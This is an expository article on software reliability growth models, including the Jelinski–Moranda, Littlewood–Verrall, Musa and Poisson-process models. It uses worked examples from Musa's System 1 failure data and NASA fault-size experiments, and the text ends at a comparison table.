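# Software reliability growth models and the accuracy of their predictions

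## What a failure record contains and what is to be predicted

A software reliability growth model is a probability model that predicts a program's future failures from its past ones while programmers are still fixing its faults. Engineers have used such models since the early 1970s, mainly to judge how reliable a program has become during testing and how much more testing it needs. Published models often give conflicting predictions, which led researchers in the 1980s to score each model on the accuracy of its past predictions. More recently, some researchers have tried the same kind of modelling on self-driving cars and machine learning. All these models use much the same data, a record of when the system failed and how much it was used between failures.

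### Faults and failures

A failure is an event in which a running system does not do what its requirements specify. A fault is a defect in the software that causes a failure when the program receives certain inputs. A payroll program that mishandles 29 February always contains the fault, but it fails only when it processes that date. One fault can cause many failures, and some faults never cause any.

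Software does not wear out, as Lyu points out in *Software Reliability Theory* (2002). A bearing fails because the metal has changed. A program that fails this morning may be, line for line, the program that ran well yesterday, and if the same inputs come back in the same circumstances, so does the failure. For this reason engineers often call software failures "systematic" and contrast them with the "random" failures of hardware, which makes it sound as though probability had no business here. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, considers that terminology very misleading. "Systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure. It does not describe when. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next turn up, so nobody knows when the program will next fail. (Even the mechanism can look erratic in practice, because some failures depend on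 what other programs on the same computer happen to be doing.)

In an earlier essay, *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (1996), Bev Littlewood, a statistician at City University in London, described the unknowns other than the order of the inputs. Nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make the program fail. Repairs add uncertainty because a fix may not work or may introduce a new fault. Even a perfect fix improves reliability by an unknown amount, which depends on how often the fault would have caused a failure if it had stayed.

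### Exposure and Musa's System 1

A useful failure record measures exposure, the amount of use during which failures could have occurred. Dates of failures mean little on their own, because a program may get through a weekend without failing only because nobody ran it. For a program that runs continuously, the usual measure is execution time, the number of seconds the processor spends on it. *Guidelines for statistical testing*, a manual from the Centre for Software Reliability, recommends counting the demands on a safety system that acts only occasionally, such as one that protects an industrial plant. Argonne National Laboratory's *Quantitative Software Reliability Analysis of Computer Codes Relevant to Nuclear Safety* (1981) notes that a failure rate over time has little significance for an analysis program, whose user wants to know whether a particular run will give the right answer.

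The inter-failure time is the exposure between one failure and the next. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment.

The software engineer John Musa collected one of the best-known failure records, System 1, from a command and control program of 21,700 instructions, the work of nine programmers. It contains 136 failures. Argonne printed the whole of it, and it begins like this:

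| Failure | Seconds since the previous failure | Total seconds | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 | 2 |
| 3 | 113 | 146 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 227 | 10 |
| 5 | 115 | 342 | 11 |
| 6 | 9 | 351 | 11 |
| 7 | 2 | 353 | 17 |
| 8 | 91 | 444 | 20 |
| 9 | 112 | 556 | 20 |
| 10 | 15 | 571 | 20 |

The last column shows how calendar time can mislead. On day 20 failures were coming more slowly in execution time, but the daily count made the program seem to be getting much worse, with nine failures that day after only seven on all the days before. The first seven failures came within 353 seconds of execution, about one every 50 seconds, and the nine on day 20 took another 703 seconds, or one every 78. The entire record spans 92 days but covers less than 25 hours of execution.

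Someone also has to decide which failures to count. Musa left out a failure that recurred before programmers had corrected its fault, and he counted a failure caused by an earlier correction as a new one. Such rules can matter more than the choice of model. Argonne reproduces data from another project in which analysts counted the errors in one set of problem reports under four different definitions of a valid software error and got 1,138, 1,483, 2,707 and 2,362.

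Some projects record the number of failures in each period instead of the time of each failure. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Littlewood, divided System 1 into 55 periods, the first 21 of them 1,000 seconds long and the rest 2,000; the first ten contain 15, 5, 4, 3, 1, 10, 4, 6, 1 and 0 failures. Argonne observes that failure times can be converted into counts, but counts can't be converted back into the original times. Lyu describes assigning each period's failures random times within that period. These times are invented, and he tells users to check how well a model fits them. Some records are less useful than either form. When Argonne examined the nuclear laboratories' own logs, they often gave only the dates of code changes. Those changes might not have corrected faults, and any faults they did correct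 might not have caused failures.

### Growth, and how noisy it is

Reliability growth is a fall in the failure rate as programmers find and fix faults. System 1 shows a large fall, since its first 15 inter-failure times average 65 seconds and its last 15 average about 2,140 seconds.

Individual entries vary widely. The program ran for 5,509 seconds before its 123rd failure, then failed again after 100 seconds and once more after 10. Three of the 136 entries are zero. In the counts, a period with one failure comes right before a period with ten. A reader who saw only a few entries could easily mistake good luck for improvement, or bad luck for a botched repair, so the subject needs probability models as well as lines drawn through the data.

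Hardware engineers also change a design when tests expose its weaknesses, and they modelled the resulting growth in reliability before anyone did so for software. Lyu traces one such model to Northrop Aircraft in 1956. The most influential observation came from J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric. In *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (1964), he reported that several quite different mechanical and electromechanical systems improved at very similar rates during development. SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, counts five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine.

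Duane's method needs only arithmetic and graph paper. At each failure, an engineer divides the total operating time so far by the number of failures so far and plots this average against the total time, with both axes logarithmic. The points tend to fall on a straight line. *Duane plots*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, works through a 1,500-hour test with eight failures, the first at 33 hours and the last at 1,499. The average time per failure rises from 33 hours to 187, and the fitted line has a slope of 0.437. The average includes the early period, when failures were more frequent, so it understates the time between failures at the end of the test, which is estimated at 333 hours. NIST gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the range of slopes for nearly all such tests. System 1 is software, but its average also rises, from 160 seconds after 40 failures to 652 after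 all 136, and a line through those two points has a slope of just over 0.5.

### The prediction task

Suppose that a program has failed i − 1 times and that programmers have tried to fix the fault each time. The record contains the inter-failure times t₁, t₂, and so on up to tᵢ₋₁. The next one, Tᵢ, has a capital letter because it is still unobserved. The task is to predict the probability distribution of Tᵢ, which gives the probability that the program will fail within any given length of use. After the next failure, its time is added to the record and the task is repeated for Tᵢ₊₁. Every such prediction assumes that future use will resemble the recorded use.

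Predicting failures is harder than ordinary statistics because the program keeps changing. A factory can test a thousand identical light bulbs and average the results, but each inter-failure time comes from a slightly different program and is the only observation of that program.

Abdel-Ghaly divides a prediction system into three parts. The first is the growth model, which gives the general form of the distribution but leaves its parameters open. The second is a method of estimating those parameters from the failure record, and the third is a rule that turns the estimates into a prediction about the next failure. A realistic model can still predict badly if either of the other two parts is poor.

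### The probability tools

If an unchanged program fails at a constant rate of one failure per 100 seconds, its inter-failure times follow the exponential distribution. The probability that it runs for t seconds without failure is e^(−t/100), which is 37% for 100 seconds. This probability does not depend on how long the program has already run, so a program that has just run for an hour without failure is as likely to fail in the next 100 seconds as it was at the start. The distribution describes unchanged software fairly well when its inputs arrive in haphazard order. *Software reliability*, which reports an experiment with repeated runs and independently generated inputs, found that inter-failure times were very nearly exponential.

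The cumulative distribution, F(t), is the probability that the failure comes at or before time t. In the example, F(50) is 39%. The density, f(t), is the slope of F at t, or the probability per second. At 50 seconds it is about 0.006, so the program has about a 0.6% chance of failing between 50 and 51 seconds.

The analyst doesn't know the true failure rate and has to estimate it from the recorded times. A simple example assumes that the rate stayed constant over the first five times of System 1, which are 3, 30, 113, 81 and 115 seconds. Each candidate rate gives a probability density for each of the five times, and the product of the five densities is the likelihood of that rate. The likelihood is highest at five failures divided by 342 seconds, or about one failure per 68 seconds, so this rate is the maximum likelihood estimate. One failure per 30 seconds has a likelihood about a tenth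 as large. In a growth model the rate differs from one failure to the next, and a computer usually has to search for the maximum.

The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior, a distribution describing what someone believes about the unknown rate before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes what that person should believe afterwards. In an example from Argonne, an expert is 90% certain that a program's chance of miscalculating an important safety quantity is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 20. A prior that matches this opinion gives about a 3% chance of failure in a single run. If the program then completed 100 runs without a failure, the laboratory's updating formula would lower that chance to about 1.7%.

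### Questions a user may ask

"How reliable is it?" can mean several things, and a prediction system that answers one version well may do badly on another.

A user may want to know the program's current reliability, expressed as a failure rate or as an average time to the next failure. Littlewood uses one growth model to give a series of these average times for a command and control program whose running times match those of System 1. After the 40th failure, the estimated average is 289 seconds, and after the 130th it is 1,054 seconds.

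The median time to the next failure is the length of time that the program has an even chance of running without failing. If times between failures are exponentially distributed with an average of 100 seconds, the median is only 69 seconds, because a few very long runs pull the average up. Abdel-Ghaly preferred medians for comparing models, partly because for some models the average does not exist or is hard to calculate.

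A project manager is more likely to ask how much more testing the program needs before it meets a target, such as an average of ten hours between failures. The distribution of the next failure time is not enough to answer this, because the answer depends on faults that nobody has found yet and repairs that nobody has made. The model therefore has to extrapolate the reliability growth, perhaps over dozens of failures.

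The number of faults remaining is the least useful quantity to predict, because it does not determine how often a program fails. A program with 1,000 faults that each surface once in 5,000 years fails about once every five years, far less often than a program with a single fault that surfaces daily. Estimates of the number are also unreliable. When Argonne fitted several models to failure data, the estimated total number of faults tended to be only slightly above the number testers had already found, which made testing look nearly complete. The laboratory concluded that projects should not use the estimated number of remaining faults to decide when to stop testing, and should instead use a quantity such as the average time between detections.

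## The first models, 1967 to 1975

The earliest known attempt at a software reliability growth model is *Program Errors as a Birth-and-Death Process*, a report dated 4 December 1967 by G. R. Hudson of the System Development Corporation, an American software company. A birth-and-death process is a count that goes up or down by one at random moments. Here the count is the number of errors in a program, which rises when a programmer makes a mistake and falls when someone corrects one. *Development of an Environment for Software Reliability Model Selection* (Elewa, 1992) traces the idea to this report, as does *Good enough reliability models*, a post on the blog Shape of Code whose author asks readers for a copy of the report.

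Three models published between 1972 and 1975 had far more influence. All three treat the program as a black box, using only its failure record. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how a repair changes the failure rate.

### Jelinski and Moranda: every fix helps equally

Z. Jelinski and P. B. Moranda published their model in 1972, while working for the McDonnell Douglas Astronautics Company. According to Farr's *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* (1983), they developed it for the US Navy's tactical data system and for parts of the Apollo program. Martin Shooman published a similar model at almost the same time, and Farr treats the two as equivalent.

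In the model, a program starts with N faults. Each fault causes its first failure after an exponentially distributed time with rate φ, independently of the others. When a failure occurs, the programmers immediately remove the fault that caused it, without introducing a new one. N and φ are unknown.

While k faults remain, the program fails as soon as any one of them is triggered, so their rates add up to kφ. Before failure i the programmers have made i − 1 fixes and N − i + 1 faults remain. The failure rate is therefore

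φ(N − i + 1).

The rate stays constant between failures and drops by φ at each fix. Its graph is a staircase of N equal steps down to zero.

Farr finds it hard to imagine a process in which every correction is perfect. To allow for the delay before a fault is fixed, he suggests leaving out repeat failures, as Musa did in System 1. He also suggests fitting separate models to failures of different severity. A more damaging objection, that some faults cause failures far more often than others, led to several later models.

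To estimate N and φ from n inter-failure times, an analyst multiplies together the n exponential densities, as in any maximum likelihood calculation. The logarithm of the product is

log L = Σ log(N − i + 1) + n log φ − φ Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ,

where each sum runs from i = 1 to n. For any given N, the best φ is

φ = n / Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ.

The bottom of this fraction is the total exposure of all the faults. If six faults are present for ten hours, they contribute 60 fault-hours. Dividing the number of failures by the number of fault-hours gives the rate per fault. The best N then has to satisfy

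Σ 1/(N − i + 1) = n / (N − Σ(i − 1)tᵢ / Σtᵢ).

This equation has no closed-form solution, so a computer solves it numerically. Given the estimates of N and φ, the predicted mean time to the next failure is 1/((N − n)φ), and the median is about 69% of the mean.

### Five failure times

Suppose a program fails after 10 hours of use, then at further intervals of 12, 20, 25 and 30 hours, so that it appears to be improving steadily. If N, the initial number of faults, is 6, the total exposure of the faults is 6×10 + 5×12 + 4×20 + 3×25 + 2×30 = 335 fault-hours, so φ is 5/335, or one failure per 67 hours for each fault. The fitted mean times are 11.2, 13.4, 16.8, 22.3 and 33.5 hours, close to the recorded ones. One fault remains, so the predicted mean time to the next failure is 67 hours.

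The estimating equation confirms that 6 is the best whole number. At N = 6 its two sides are 1.450 and 1.448, and they become equal at about 6.03. But other values of N fit nearly as well:

| N | Log-likelihood | Fitted mean time to the first failure | Predicted mean time to the sixth failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −19.53 | 9.5 hours | no further failure |
| 6 | −19.44 | 11.2 hours | 67 hours |
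| 7 | −19.46 | 12.3 hours | 43 hours |
| Unlimited | −19.83 | 19.4 hours | 19.4 hours |

In the last row, N grows without limit while φ shrinks towards zero, with their product fixed at 5/97. Each fix then removes a negligible share of the faults, so the program's failure rate stays constant.

Differences in log-likelihood are easier to judge as likelihood ratios. The record is 98% as likely with N = 7 as with N = 6, and 92% as likely with N = 5. Even if the program isn't improving, the record is 68% as likely. Five failures are too few to distinguish between these cases, yet in one the program has no faults left and in another it will probably fail again within a day. A user who sees only the best estimate gets a prediction of 67 hours, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

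### Why the estimate of N is unstable

Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, explain the difficulty with a graph. Under the model, the failure rate plotted against the number of fixes is a straight line that starts at Nφ on the vertical axis and reaches zero at N on the horizontal axis. The data come from the left part of the graph, so they give a fair idea of where the line starts. Finding N means extending the line until it reaches zero, and a small error in the slope can move that point a long way. The table shows the same effect. As N goes from 5 to 7, the fitted time to the first failure changes by only three hours, while the prediction for the sixth failure goes from never to 43 hours.

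A single observation can have a large effect on the estimate of N. If the fifth time in the example had been 40 hours instead of 30, the best whole-number estimate would have been 5, and the program would have appeared to have no faults left. If it had been 3 hours, the estimate would have been infinite. Even if N really were 6 and φ had its fitted value, the fifth time would have about a 30% chance of being long enough to give an estimate of 5 and about a 10% chance of being short enough to give an infinite one.

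Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, worked out exactly when the estimate is infinite. It is finite only if

Σ(i − 1)tᵢ / Σ(i − 1) > Σtᵢ / n.

The right side is the ordinary average of the inter-failure times. The left side is a weighted average that gives more weight to later times, so the condition holds when later times tend to be longer. This is equivalent to the least-squares line through the times sloping upward. In the example, the weighted average is 24.7 hours and the ordinary average is 19.4, so the estimate of N is finite. With the same five times in reverse order, the weighted average is 14.1 hours and the estimate of N is infinite.

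This is reasonable behaviour for a growth model fitted to a record without growth, but a user may not recognise it. Littlewood and Sofer point out that a computer searching for the maximum will keep increasing N, which looks like a fault in the search routine. Littlewood and Verrall traced many of the model's nonsensical results to records in which reliability was getting worse, and they recommended checking the condition before estimating anything. Failing the check doesn't prove that the model is wrong for a program, since even data simulated from the model with a finite N will sometimes fail it.

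Both extremes occur in real records. In System 5, one of Musa's data sets, Littlewood and Sofer found that the estimate of N stayed infinite for the first 150 failures. In System 3, from the 25th failure to the 38th, the estimate equalled the number of failures so far. This implied that the latest fix had removed the last fault, but the program kept failing. System 40 had many infinite estimates in the first half of the record and estimates of zero remaining faults between the 76th failure and the 99th.

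The second kind of error, which Argonne met in a milder form, is the more dangerous one. Forman and Singpurwalla (1977), in *An Empirical Stopping Rule for Debugging and Testing Computer Software*, had proposed a safeguard against it. According to Farr, the error tends to arise when the later inter-failure times are much longer than the earlier ones. Their rule has two stages:

- If the estimate of N is well above the number of failures so far, testing continues until the next failure and the analyst estimates again.
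- If the two numbers are close, the analyst calculates how likely the record is under other values of N, relative to the best one. Theory predicts that with plenty of data these relative likelihoods follow a bell-shaped curve. If they do, the estimate is trustworthy. If they do not, testing continues.

The five-failure example would not pass, because its relative likelihood never falls below 68%, however large N becomes, whereas a bell curve drops almost to zero on both sides.

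The rule guards against stopping too early, but it doesn't improve the estimate in the meantime. Forman and Singpurwalla found that estimates of N and φ are reliable only near the end of debugging, when almost all the faults are gone. Littlewood and Sofer object that this is little help to someone who doesn't know whether the end is near. They also found that the worst results for System 3 came at the end of the record, when the estimates used the most data.

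To avoid relying on a single value of N, Littlewood and Sofer described the program by its initial failure rate and the size of each step, gave both flat priors, and averaged the predictions over the posterior. This requires a small change to the model, because the last step may be smaller than the others. The result includes a probability that the program is now free of faults, which is about 29% for the five times above. That seems a fairer summary than either "one fault left" or "none". The change improved predictions on real data, although Littlewood and Sofer still found them too optimistic in most cases.

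### Littlewood and Verrall: a fix may do harm

*A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software* (Littlewood and Verrall, 1973) takes a different approach to repair, treating the failure rate as uncertain before and after every fix. The model does not count faults, so it has no N.

Let λᵢ be the failure rate while the program is running towards failure i. Given λᵢ, the inter-failure time is exponential, as before. Nobody knows λᵢ, so the model describes it by a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities. Its density is

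ψ(i)^α λ^(α−1) e^(−ψ(i)λ) / Γ(α),

where Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The average rate is α/ψ(i). The shape parameter α controls how uncertain the rate is, with a small α meaning a wide spread around the average.

The function ψ(i) determines how reliability changes from one failure to the next. Abdel-Ghaly uses a straight line, ψ(i) = β₁ + β₂i. If β₂ is positive, ψ(i) grows with every repair and the average failure rate falls, and if β₂ is negative, reliability gets worse. Littlewood and Sofer suggest using a model of this kind, which can represent both growth and decay, for records like System 5.

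The average rate falls smoothly, but the model draws each rate independently, so the rate after a repair can be higher than the rate before it. With the illustrative values α = 2 and ψ(i) = 7 + 10i, the average rate is 2/57 per hour before the fifth failure and 2/67 before the sixth, a drop of 15%. Yet the sixth rate would be higher than the fifth in about 44% of cases, compared with none in the Jelinski–Moranda model. The model doesn't distinguish whether the repair in these cases introduced a worse fault or made no useful difference.

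To predict the next failure, an analyst averages over all the rates the program might have. Writing ψ for ψ(i), the probability of running for t hours without failure is

P(Tᵢ > t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × ψ^α λ^(α−1) e^(−ψλ) / Γ(α) dλ.

The two exponentials combine into e^(−(ψ+t)λ). What remains is a gamma density with ψ + t in place of ψ, apart from the constant in front, so the integral is

P(Tᵢ > t) = (ψ / (ψ + t))^α.

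This is a Pareto distribution. It has a longer tail than the exponential, because there is always some chance that the program has a very low failure rate and will run for a very long time. Setting the probability to one half gives the median:

median = ψ(2^(1/α) − 1).

The mean is ψ/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. Otherwise the tail is so long that the mean is infinite, although the median is still finite.

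### What a quiet spell means

The two models also disagree about a program that has been running for a while without failing. In the Jelinski–Moranda model its failure rate is the same as it was immediately after the last fix. In the Littlewood–Verrall model the rate after t failure-free hours is

α / (ψ(i) + t),

which falls as t increases.

With the illustrative values above, ψ(6) is 67 and the predicted mean time to the sixth failure is 67 hours, the same as in the Jelinski–Moranda example. The Littlewood–Verrall failure rate starts at one per 33.5 hours, then falls to one per 67 after 67 hours without a failure and one per 134 after 201 hours. The Jelinski–Moranda rate stays at one per 67 hours. The medians therefore differ, at 28 hours for Littlewood–Verrall and 46 for Jelinski–Moranda. The chance of running for 400 hours without failure is 2.1% under Littlewood–Verrall and 0.26% under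 Jelinski–Moranda.

While a program runs without failing, the failure rate an observer should expect falls, even though nobody has changed the program. A program with a high failure rate would probably have failed already, so every hour without a failure makes a low rate more plausible. Farr describes this as growing confidence in the program. The Jelinski–Moranda prediction does not include this effect, because once the analyst has estimated N and φ, the calculation treats them as known.

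The Littlewood–Verrall rate can also rise at a failure. In the illustration, it falls to one per 43.5 hours during the 30 hours before the fifth failure, then returns to one per 33.5 hours after the repair. The model assumes that the new rate is independent of the old one, apart from the trend in ψ(i), so it discards the evidence from those 30 failure-free hours, and the repair lowers the average rate too little to make up for that loss. The assumption is strong, since the repair leaves most of the program unchanged.

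The parameters are again estimated by maximum likelihood. For any given ψ(i), the best α is n divided by Σ log(1 + tᵢ/ψ(i)), and a computer searches for β₁ and β₂. The five times from the earlier example are much more regular than exponential times usually are, so they show no sign of extra uncertainty in the rates, and the estimate of α goes to infinity. The Pareto distribution then becomes exponential, with a predicted mean time to the sixth failure of about 34 hours. That is half the Jelinski–Moranda prediction from the same data, although the log-likelihood of −19.42 is almost identical.

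### Musa: a different clock

In both models, t can be any measure of time, such as seconds of processor time or days on a calendar. In *A Theory of Software Reliability and Its Application* (1975), Musa, the engineer who collected the System 1 record, argued for processor time and built a model around it.

Calendar dates can mislead, as they did in System 1. Farr recommends processor time for every model of this type because it reflects changes in testing effort from one period to the next. Processor time also makes results easier to apply to customers, because a rate per hour of execution holds whether someone runs the program for ten hours a week or a hundred, as long as they use it in the same way.

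Apart from the clock, Musa's model is close to that of Jelinski and Moranda, which Littlewood and Sofer say he used as a basis. Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, gives its usual form. If τ is the execution time so far, the expected number of failures is

μ(τ) = ν(1 − e^(−φτ)),

where ν is the number of failures to be expected if testing went on for ever. The failure rate is the slope of this curve:

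νφe^(−φτ) = φ(ν − μ(τ)).

The right side shows that the rate falls linearly with the expected number of failures, by φ for each one. It falls exponentially with execution time, because failures become rarer and each further reduction in the rate takes longer.

Abdel-Ghaly shows that the assumptions of the earlier Jelinski–Moranda model lead to exactly this process if N is a Poisson random variable with mean ν instead of a fixed number. The failure rate then declines smoothly with execution time, whether or not the program fails, instead of dropping in steps with each fix.

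A project manager can use the formulas to calculate how much more testing a program needs. Suppose ν is 100 failures and φ is 0.01 per hour. The program starts at one failure per hour of execution, and after 50 failures it is down to one every two hours. To reach one every ten hours, the rate has to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, which takes 40 more failures at 0.01 per failure. The execution time required is log(0.5/0.1)/0.01, or about 161 hours. Another tenfold improvement, to one failure every hundred hours, would take only nine more failures but another 230 hours.

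### Back to the calendar

A manager can't put 161 hours of processor time into a schedule, so Musa added a method for converting it into calendar time. Karanta describes it in terms of three resources, any of which may hold up a project: the people who run the tests, the programmers who fix the faults, and the computer. The amount of each resource required is approximately

θ₁ × (execution time) + θ₂ × (number of failures),

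with separate values of θ₁ and θ₂ for each resource. Testers are needed for every hour of execution and have extra work to do when something fails. Programmers who fix faults are needed mainly when there are failures.

Dividing the amount required by the amount available per week gives the number of weeks. At any moment the resource that takes longest sets the pace. Here is how it might work for the 161 hours and 40 failures above, with invented figures:

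| Resource | Required | Available per week | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | 2 hours per execution hour, 3 per failure: 442 hours | 120 hours | 3.7 |
| Programmers fixing faults | 10 hours per failure: 400 hours | 40 hours | 10 |
| Computer | 1.5 hours per execution hour, 1 per failure: 281 hours | 80 hours | 3.5 |

The programmers are the bottleneck throughout this stage of testing, so it takes ten weeks. Hiring more testers would not shorten it. Later, once failures are more than about 13 hours apart, the programmers can keep up and the computer becomes the bottleneck.

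The 40 hours available from the programmers could represent two people who each spend half their time on repairs. Musa did not assume that they would be fully occupied, because failures arrive irregularly and a backlog of faults would build up if every programmer were always busy. He set a limit on the length of each programmer's queue and calculated from it how much of their time the project could use.

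To make the conversion, a project has to know its staffing, its computer time and six values of θ, and it has to assume that the resources stay constant over the period in question. An advantage of keeping the two calculations separate is that errors in any of these affect the date but not the reliability estimate. If a team loses half its testers, it needs a new schedule, but its failure record in execution time is as good as before. Karanta calls the model perhaps the most popular software reliability model.

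Its estimates are no more stable than those of its predecessor. Fitted to the five intervals of 10, 12, 20, 25 and 30 hours, the formula above gives a ν of about 47 failures, whereas the Jelinski–Moranda model gives six faults. The smooth version estimates growth from when the failures occur within the whole test, and growth should concentrate them near the beginning. These five came at 10, 22, 42, 67 and 97 hours, an average of 47.6, which is barely earlier than the midpoint of 48.5. The fitted model therefore shows almost no improvement and puts the current failure rate at one per 20.5 hours, compared with one per 34 for Littlewood–Verrall and one per 67 for Jelinski–Moranda.

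## Many models and conflicting answers, 1975 to 1986

Jelinski, Moranda and Musa all assumed that each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Littlewood objected that some faults cause failures far more often than others, so fixing them must lower the rate far more. Suppose a program has two faults, one triggered by one input in ten and the other by one in a thousand. There is a 99% chance that the first failure comes from the one-in-ten fault, and fixing that fault removes 99% of the failure rate. Under the Jelinski–Moranda model, each fix would remove half of the original rate.

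Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so successive fixes reduce the failure rate by less and less. A plot of the failure rate against the number of fixes drops steeply and then levels off. A straight line fitted to the steep part reaches zero too soon, which is one way the Jelinski–Moranda model can estimate that a program is nearly fault-free when many faults that rarely cause failures remain.

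### Measuring the size of faults

An ordinary failure record gives little information about the size of a fault, because a programmer removes the fault after it causes one failure. Phyllis Nagel and James Skrivan of Boeing avoided this problem by debugging the same programs repeatedly in an experiment for NASA, which they reported in *Software reliability* (1982).

Two programmers each wrote programs for three problems, including a missile-tracking simulation and satellite calculations. The experimenters ran each of the six programs on random inputs and compared the output with that of an established program for the same problem. When the outputs differed, the experimenters recorded which fault was responsible and the number of executions since the last failure, then corrected the fault. They did this 50 times for each program, restoring all the faults and using new random inputs for each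 run. To estimate the size of a fault, they divided the number of runs in which it caused a failure by the number of executions during which it was present.

A second report, written with F. W. Scholz and also called *Software reliability* (1984), gives recalculated figures for one of the missile-tracking programs. The largest of its ten known faults caused a failure in 82% of executions, and each of the two smallest in about one execution in 58,000. The table compares the program's measured chance of failure with what ten equal faults would have given:

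| Faults corrected | Measured chance of failure per execution | With ten equal faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.0020 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.49 |

The first two fixes removed 99.7% of the failure rate, partly because the program had passed only a few test cases before the experiment began. Any ordinary testing would have caught a fault that made four in five executions fail. Even among the other eight faults, though, failure rates differed by a factor of about 70. All six programs contradicted the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate, and Nagel and Skrivan concluded that this invalidated many of the popular models.

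They also found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in roughly a straight line as the number of corrected faults rose, so each fix removed about the same proportion of the remaining failure rate. The same pattern appeared in the second study, which brought in more experienced programmers and some programs in assembly language. In one of the new programs, a run took 1.4 executions on average to reach its first failure and about 3,060 to get from its seventh to its eighth. Each of the first seven fixes cut the failure rate by about two thirds on average. Programmers' experience had surprisingly little effect on how steeply the line fell, although it seemed to affect where the line started.

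How often a fault causes failures also depends on how people use the program. When the experimenters reran two of the original programs with inputs concentrated nearer the equator, one fault's chance of causing a failure fell from 8% to 1.3% per execution. Another fault, which had caused failures in about 1% of executions, caused none.

Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) points out that replication is very rare in software engineering, but other researchers did repeat this experiment. Dunham and Pierce tested radar-tracking programs and again found faults of very different sizes and an approximately log-linear fall in the failure rate. They also found signs that faults interact. If two faults partly hide each other, fixing one can make the program worse, and none of the models that assume perfect fixes allows for this.

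These were small programs, each written by one person. Edward Adams of IBM studied large commercial products in a paper published in 1984. He wanted to know whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet troubled them. Unusually, his data included how much customers used the products. IBM had this information because it charged customers by machine use, as Jones explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020). Roughly a third of the faults would each appear at a single installation only about once in 5,000 years. Such faults come to light only because thousands of customers run the same software.

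Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive fixing came from a small number of large faults, which customers met early in a product's life. After the code had been used for some hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off fixing problems only when they occurred, since fixes cost money to install and sometimes introduced new faults. The results from IBM's customers agree with those from NASA's random inputs, and because the two sources have little in common, this is good evidence that faults normally differ in size.

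### Littlewood's model of unequal faults

In 1981 Littlewood published a model that keeps the N faults of Jelinski and Moranda but gives each its own failure rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. The average fault starts with a rate of α/β. If a fault has not shown itself after a total execution time of τ, it is probably one of the smaller ones, and Abdel-Ghaly shows by Bayes' theorem that its expected rate is then α/(β + τ). After n fixes, N − n faults remain and the program's failure rate is

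(N − n)α / (β + τ).

Each fix lowers this rate by α/(β + τ), so later fixes lower it less. The rate also falls between failures because τ keeps growing, much as in the Littlewood–Verrall model. The total number of failures is finite because each of the N faults causes one failure before programmers remove it.

If a program has 100 faults, with α = 1 and β = 100 hours, the average fault causes one failure per 100 hours, so the program starts at one failure per hour. After 100 hours the programmers can expect to have found half the faults. The other half have an average rate of one failure per 200 hours, so the program fails once every four hours. If all the faults had had the same failure rate, removing half would only have brought the program to one failure every two hours.

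To predict the next failure, an analyst needs the chance that every remaining fault stays hidden for another t hours. Each one does so with probability ((β + τ)/(β + τ + t))^α, and for all of them together this becomes

P(T > t) = ((β + τ) / (β + τ + t))^((N − n)α).

This is a Pareto distribution. In the example, the median time to the next failure is about 2.8 hours. The more realistic model has an extra parameter, so an analyst has to estimate three parameters from a record that often has barely enough data to estimate two.

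### Failures as a Poisson process

Another group of models treats failures as a Poisson process instead of following individual faults. In these models, failures occur at random at a rate that depends only on how long the program has run. The numbers of failures in separate periods are independent, so once an analyst has fixed the parameters, a burst of failures this week doesn't change the forecast for next week.

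Goel and Okumoto (1979) assumed that programmers find faults at a rate proportional to the number still to be found. Writing μ(τ) for the expected number of failures so far and ν for the eventual total, as in Musa's model, this means

μ′(τ) = φ(ν − μ(τ)).

Starting from no failures at time zero, the solution is Musa's mean curve, μ(τ) = ν(1 − e^(−φτ)), so the failure rate is again

νφe^(−φτ).

For anyone who measures use in the same way and estimates the parameters by the same method, the two models give identical forecasts.

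The total number of failures is finite and follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν, so there is always some chance that the last failure has already happened. Even if that chance is only a few in a million, it makes the average time to the next failure infinite.

Musa and Okumoto (1984) proposed a rate that falls more slowly:

γ / (β + τ).

The expected number of failures is then γ log(1 + τ/β), which grows without limit but ever more slowly. In terms of μ, the number of failures expected so far, the failure rate is (γ/β)e^(−μ/γ), so each expected failure lowers the rate by the same percentage. This is close to the log-linear pattern in the NASA experiments. A program whose programmers fix every fault for good can't fail infinitely many times, but treating the number of failures as infinite can be a convenient approximation when there are very many small faults.

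### Three curves through one record

The choice between a finite and an infinite total might seem easy to settle with data. The table shows why it isn't. The parameters are chosen so that under each model the program starts at one failure per hour and has an expected 50 failures in its first 100 hours:

| | Goel–Okumoto | Littlewood | Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures by 50 hours | 34.5 | 33.3 | 32.4 |
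| Expected failures by 100 hours | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hours per failure at 100 hours | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Expected failures by 200 hours | 60 | 67 | 71 |
| Expected failures by 1,000 hours | 63 | 91 | 130 |
| Eventual total | 63 | 100 | unlimited |

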